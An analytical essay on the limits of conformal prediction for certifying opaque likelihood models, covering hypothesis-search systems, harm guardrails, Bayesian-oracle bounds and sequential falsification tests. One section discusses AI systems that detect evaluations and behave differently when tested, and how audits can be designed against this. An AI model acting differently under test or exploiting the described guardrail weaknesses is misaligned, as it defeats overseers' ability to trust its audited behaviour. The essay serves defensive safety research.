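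For scientific questions, the calibration cases are also biased in a way that more sampling cannot fix. A question usually counts as settled only after someone has proposed the right answer, whereas for some open questions nobody has thought of it yet. Calibrating on settled questions would therefore probably underestimate how often the right answer is missing.

A vaguer statement can sometimes cover a truth that nobody proposed. Mohri and Hashimoto treat each statement as the set of all more specific statements that would make it true. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is correct because he was born at Sinking Spring Farm in that state, even if the model has no information about the farm. Likewise, "the patients swallowed something contaminated" would be true of the ice. The hospital could rely on that statement without having thought of ice, but it would still have to find the source.

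## Whether coverage can certify an opaque likelihood model

Suppose a laboratory wants to certify a model that ranks hypotheses by likelihoods nobody can inspect. Conformal prediction seems suited to the task, because its guarantee holds even if the model is wrong. An argument for such a certificate needs five premises:

1. There are past hypotheses with known truth, exchangeable with the ones to be ranked.
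2. Average coverage is enough for the intended use.
3. A set that covers shows that the ranking, or the likelihoods behind it, are right.
4. The scorer was fixed before calibration and answers alike whether or not anyone is checking it.
5. The accepted miss rate suits the stakes.

The premise about the ranking is false as it stands. The other four premises hold for some uses, and auditors can make some of them hold by design.

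### Where the known answers come from

*AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that searches a data set for hypotheses whose test results would change a language model's belief. Before each test, the system asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true and scores each reply from 0 ("definitely false") to 1 ("definitely true"). The average score is the model's belief. A Python program then tests the hypothesis on the data, and the system asks the model again. The system uses the shift in belief to guide its search, so its choice of hypotheses to test depends on opaque beliefs.

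Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, found a flaw in this ranking. The first question left out the search's earlier findings, so a hypothesis could count as surprising even if it followed from them. When the prompt included the 25 most similar earlier findings, the average number of surprising hypotheses in a run of 200 fell from 85 to 53. This comparison uses the model's own belief after the test as its standard, so it can reveal redundant discoveries but not whether the later belief is right.

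The program gives a verdict on every hypothesis it tests, so there are many verdicts to calibrate on. But each verdict only concerns whether one data set supports the hypothesis, so prediction sets calibrated on these verdicts would cover the verdict on a new hypothesis, not whether it is true. The search also uses earlier results to choose what to test next, so later hypotheses differ from earlier ones. As with the drug candidates, the laboratory could solve this second problem by calibrating on a random sample of the proposed hypotheses.

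Scientist AI is a harder case. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues divide the training records into factual observations, such as measurements and proven theorems, and communication acts, which record only that somebody claimed something. Most ordinary text is a communication act, so it supplies no known answers for calibration. Some questions, such as what an agent intends, may never have an observable answer. A calibration set would therefore contain many measurements and theorems, while many of the questions that matter for safety are about intentions and future harm.

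The design assumes that the same causal laws govern past and future events. If they do, the shift between past and future might change only the inputs, and weighting could correct it. But weighting could not make theorems resemble questions about intentions.

### Fifty harm queries among ten thousand

Suppose a model answers 10,000 queries about proposed actions, and 50 of them concern serious harm. The possible answers are "harm" and "no harm". A 90 percent coverage guarantee allows 1,000 misses on average, which could include all 50 harm queries. Coverage would then be 90.5 percent on the other 9,950 queries and still 90 percent overall.

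The obvious remedy is a separate threshold for harm queries. The table shows the minimum number of harm queries with known answers that this requires, and how many randomly chosen queries the auditors would have to determine the answers to, on average, to find that many.

| Miscoverage level for harm queries | Expected misses among the 50, at most | Harm queries needed | Random queries to settle |
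|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 9 | 1,800 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 99 | 19,800 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 999 | 199,800 |

These minimums guarantee coverage on average over calibration sets. To be 95 percent confident that the threshold actually used achieves that coverage, the auditors would need about three times as many cases. They could save work by looking for harm queries directly, but the ones they find would have to be exchangeable with the live ones.

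Even coverage within this group can hide the worst errors. Suppose harm would follow in only five of the 50 cases. If the model's sets contain the right answer in the other 45 cases but only "no harm" in these five, coverage in the group is 90 percent even though the model missed every harm. The auditors therefore need another threshold, based only on cases in which harm did follow. They have no such cases for a kind of disaster that has never happened, so the threshold is infinite and every set includes "harm". A guardrail that blocks an action whenever the set includes "harm" would then block every action.

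A working guardrail also makes these cases scarcer, because when it blocks an action, nobody learns whether the action would have done harm. Milder accidents and simulated disasters can supply more cases, but the auditors must assume that the model errs on these the way it would on real disasters.

Assigning a loss to each error does not remove the shortage. Suppose an ordinary miss has a loss of 1, a missed harm has a loss of 10,000, and the user wants an average loss of at most 0.1. Conformal risk control must allow for the largest possible loss on the new case, so it needs at least 99,999 calibration cases before it can exclude anything.

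Average coverage is much easier to defend when a laboratory uses the model only to choose which hypothesis to test next. A miss then means the laboratory overlooks an idea, perhaps only for a while, and one miss in ten may well be acceptable.

### Right sets from wrong likelihoods

Even a random scorer reaches its target coverage, so evidence of a good ranking would have to come from small sets. If every set contains only the model's first choice and coverage is 90 percent, that choice is right 90 percent of the time, but the odds and the order of the remaining hypotheses could still be wrong.

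Even a correct posterior does not show that the likelihoods are right, because the posterior also depends on the prior. In the hospital example, the network gave the salad a likelihood of 0.02 instead of 0.06. If the investigators had also made a mistake in the prior, the two errors could have cancelled out and left the posterior correct.

| Explanation | Correct prior | Mistaken prior | Likelihood from the network | Posterior from the mistaken prior |
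|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Virus | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Water tank | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The two errors cancel, so the posterior is exactly what the correct prior and likelihoods would give. No test of the posterior could reveal the errors. If the investigators later corrected their prior and kept the network, the virus would again rank first.

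To test the likelihoods themselves, the investigators would need many outbreaks with the same known cause. They could then compare the frequency of each kind of record with the probability the network gives it. Complete ward records never recur, so the investigators could make this comparison only for summaries, such as the share of patients who fell ill on the first day.

### A scorer that recognises a test

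The coverage guarantee requires the score function to stay fixed after calibration. Updating the model breaks this condition, even if the update improves the answers. The new version of AutoDiscovery also changes the basis for its scores during a search, because it can add any finding to the prompts for later hypotheses.

More worryingly, the model may behave differently when someone is testing it. Bengio and colleagues describe in their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI how this could happen without deliberate deception. Through goal misgeneralisation, a system can learn a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training and safety tests but different behaviour after deployment. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues also cites recent evidence that AI systems can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

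This can happen even if the score function never changes, because test queries may contain cues that live queries lack. Exchangeability then fails, and weighting cannot restore it if every test query contains such a cue and no live query does.

Auditors can prevent this by choosing the test cases after the model has scored the queries. They log its scores for all 10,000 live queries, then draw 1,000 at random and establish the correct answers to those. The scores cannot depend on a random draw made later, so the drawn and undrawn queries are exchangeable however the model behaves. For queries after these 10,000, the auditors still have to assume that the model and the source of the queries stay the same. The Scientist AI Predictor's design helps here, because it is meant to be stateless, with each answer depending only on the current query.

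The model might still behave differently only on questions whose answers nobody can check. The auditors can guard against this by assigning an infinite score to every sampled query whose answer they fail to determine, as they do when the true cause is missing from the list.

Errors on a rare kind of query can also go unnoticed. A random sample of 1,000 queries would contain about five of the 50 harm queries. Misses on all five would make up half a percent of the sample and hardly move the threshold, so the auditors would have to examine those five separately to see the problem.

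### Harm bounds from a Bayesian oracle

Researchers working on Scientist AI have also derived guarantees that do not require cases to be exchangeable. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the probability that an action does harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee in which one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which member. The committee's highest estimate of harm is then a safe upper bound.

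Including every conceivable theory would make the bound useless, so the method keeps a list of plausible ones. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and lists a theory if it has at least a share *c* of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose that

*c* < δ · P(true theory),

where P is the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory then stays on the list forever, and for every action

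P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) on the list.

The proof uses the same inequality as the bets against exchangeability. If the true theory generates the data and the updating is exact, the inverse of its posterior does not grow in expectation. The probability that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is therefore at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it exceeds *c*, so the list includes the true theory.

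This guarantee is stronger than coverage because it allows the data to depend on one another, and its bound holds at every time and for every action at once. But the true theory must have a positive prior, and the smaller that prior is, the smaller *c* must be. If the prior halves with each bit of length, a 40-bit theory has a prior of about 9 × 10⁻¹³. With δ = 0.05, *c* must then be below 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the list may include theories that the data have made extremely improbable.

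The proof also needs exact likelihoods. Suppose a network understates the true theory's likelihood by 10 percent for each observation and makes no such error for its rivals. After 200 observations, the odds for the true theory are too low by a factor of about 1.4 billion. The true theory can then drop off the list if a rival predicts the data almost as well.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a game with ten actions and 1,024 equally likely reward rules. An action whose reward was too high caused an explosion that ended the game. For a 95 percent guarantee, *c* had to be below about 0.00005. The guardrail rejected almost every action when *c* was very small. When *c* was large, the bound still held for many actions, but it was usually too low for those with a true harm probability of 0.5. The less dangerous actions raised the average rate at which the bound held, just as easy cases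 can raise average coverage in conformal prediction.

The game also shows why a miss rate that looks small may be too high for the stakes. Even a guardrail that used the true reward rule often allowed an explosion when it accepted a risk of up to 10 percent per action. If each of 25 actions has a 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93 percent.

Calibration could help with errors in a learned estimator, which the paper lists as an open problem. Suppose auditors have past problems in which the true theory later became known. For each one, they calculate the largest *c* that would have kept the true theory on the list, then use these values to set *c* by split conformal prediction. With at least 99 such problems, the list could contain the true theory 99 percent of the time on average, even if the network's likelihoods are wrong.

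In exchange, they would no longer have a guarantee that covers every time and every action, and the network would still have to calculate each theory's harm probability correctly. Such calibration might be feasible for a narrow field with many similar problems, but it looks hopeless for theories of the whole world, because there is only one world and nobody knows its true theory.

### The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare

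The 2026 safety argument concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing a prediction, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, and withholds the prediction if the estimated increase reaches a limit. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of harm by more than the designers accept. They measure that increase with the exact Bayesian posterior that the Predictor is trained to approximate.

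They group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. The share in every band is then at most *C* · *R* after training, and so is the average over bands:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* · *R*.

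The arithmetic is simple, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many wrong safety judgements that support one another, and that *C* is small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers.

The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to make 100 wrong judgements for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper says that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

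But that number is tiny almost entirely because the errors are assumed to be independent. If a single false belief, such as that a certain kind of advice is harmless, caused all 10,000 errors, and one Predictor in a hundred held it, the share would be 0.01. A neural network uses the same weights for every query, so its errors are probably far from independent.

Coverage tests could help expose such patterns. If a model misses 10 percent of all queries at random, it has a one in 100,000 chance of missing all five harm queries in the auditors' sample. Five misses would therefore be strong evidence of a pattern, though they would not show whether it came from an honest mistake or a hidden goal. The auditors would learn much less if all five sets contained the right answer, because a model that misses 45 percent of harm queries still has a 5 percent chance of passing. Bengio and colleagues likewise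 say that experiments can refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare but cannot certify it on their own.

Unlike the theorem, coverage tests also compare the model with actual outcomes. If the training data contain no sign of a hazard, the exact posterior may not reflect it either, and a Predictor that matches this posterior can count as safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that its safety argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes, which a coverage test counts whatever their cause. But Bengio and colleagues note that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare queries, and these are a problem for coverage tests too.

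Another suggestion, from Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, is to ask the Predictor about probabilities, such as whether the probability of a harmful event lies between 0.90 and 0.95. That statement is either true or false under the exact posterior, even though the event itself is uncertain. Bengio argues that users can trust a confident answer given enough data and computing power, and that they should block the action if the answer is uncertain. Coverage tests cannot check such intervals for realistic questions, because nobody can calculate the exact posterior to provide known answers for calibration.

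### Testing hypotheses by their predictions

A laboratory could avoid certifying the scorer by testing what each hypothesis predicts. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that does this with language models. If the hypothesis is that a gene regulates an immune signal, the null hypothesis is that it does not. One language model proposes a measurable consequence of the null hypothesis, such as no correlation between two quantities. Another checks whether the consequence follows, and a third writes code to test it and obtain a p-value.

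POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, which is never negative and has an average of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The formula is

*e* = κ · *p*^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, while a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. The system multiplies the e-values together and rejects the null hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α. If the null hypothesis is true, this happens with probability at most α, even if the system uses earlier results to choose the next test and decide when to stop. For the gene ZAP70, the first test lowered the product to 0.5, but later tests raised it to 30.8, above the threshold of 10 for α = 0.1.

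POPPER needs neither an archive of settled hypotheses nor likelihoods from a language model. When Huang and colleagues used a language model to estimate likelihood ratios instead, the test wrongly rejected between 2 and 18 percent of true null hypotheses, depending on the data set, against a limit of 10 percent. POPPER wrongly rejected between 8.2 and 10.3 percent.

The user still has to trust a language model, but now to check that each tested consequence follows from the null hypothesis, as the guarantee requires. Without this check, the rate of wrong rejections rose to between 13 and 34 percent. The checker was also somewhat lenient, accepting 85 percent of the proposed tests in a sample where human raters accepted 77 percent. When a weaker language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran the system, the rate of wrong rejections reached 78 percent on one data set.

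Error rates may also be higher in real research. Huang and colleagues created true null hypotheses by shuffling columns of data, which removes the associations between them. In practice, a gene might be correlated with a disease because both depend on something else. The system could then wrongly confirm that the gene causes the disease, even though the p-value is correct.

An opaque likelihood model can still contribute to an e-value. Let *p*₀ be the probability of the data under the null hypothesis, and *q* the network's probability under the hypothesis of interest. If *q* sums to 1, the average of *q*/*p*₀ under the null hypothesis is

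Σ *p*₀ · (*q*/*p*₀) = Σ *q* = 1.

The ratio is therefore a valid e-value even if *q* is badly wrong. Suppose half of all patients eat the salad. If it is harmless, half of those who fall ill should have eaten it, whereas the network predicts 80 percent if it is contaminated. Each sick patient who ate the salad multiplies the e-value by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each one who did not multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the 80 percent figure were wrong, contamination would be harder to detect, but the guarantee would still hold.

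The null probability must be right. Suppose the salad is harmless, but 60 percent of the sick patients ate it because it was popular on a ward with a virus. Each patient then multiplies the expected e-value by 1.12, so after 40 independent patients it is 93, although it should be at most 1. The method therefore requires trust in only one likelihood instead of all of them, and a randomised experiment may justify that trust.

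A hypothesis that passes may still be false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and the tests confirm 60 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones. The laboratory then has 30 true and 95 false confirmations, so 76 percent of its confirmed hypotheses are false. To lower that share, it would need a stricter limit or a method that bounds the share of false items on a shortlist.

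### A certificate for the outbreak model

A useful certificate is still possible if it describes the prediction sets and the cases behind them. Suppose a national health agency uses a model to rank the causes of outbreaks, and contaminated water is the rare cause it most wants to avoid missing. If the agency logs the scores first and draws the calibration cases at random, it could write:

> This certificate applies to version 3 of the model and its current list of causes. We logged the model's scores for 10,000 outbreaks, drew 1,000 at random and asked laboratories to determine their causes. We counted the score as infinite if the cause was not on the list or the laboratories could not determine it. A prediction set contains every listed cause whose score is no higher than the 916th smallest of the 1,000 scores. With 95 percent confidence, at least 90 percent of such sets will contain the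 cause that a laboratory would confirm. Contaminated water also enters the set if its score is no higher than the highest it received in 40 separate outbreaks that laboratories had traced to water. With 95 percent confidence, sets for at least 92 percent of future outbreaks that laboratories would trace to water will include it. These figures assume that new outbreaks are independent draws from the same source as the calibration cases, and that the 40 water outbreaks are typical of future ones. The certificate lapses if the model, the list of causes or the source of outbreaks changes. It does not give the probability that a particular set is right, or certify the model's likelihoods, its ranking of the causes or its coverage for any other group of outbreaks.
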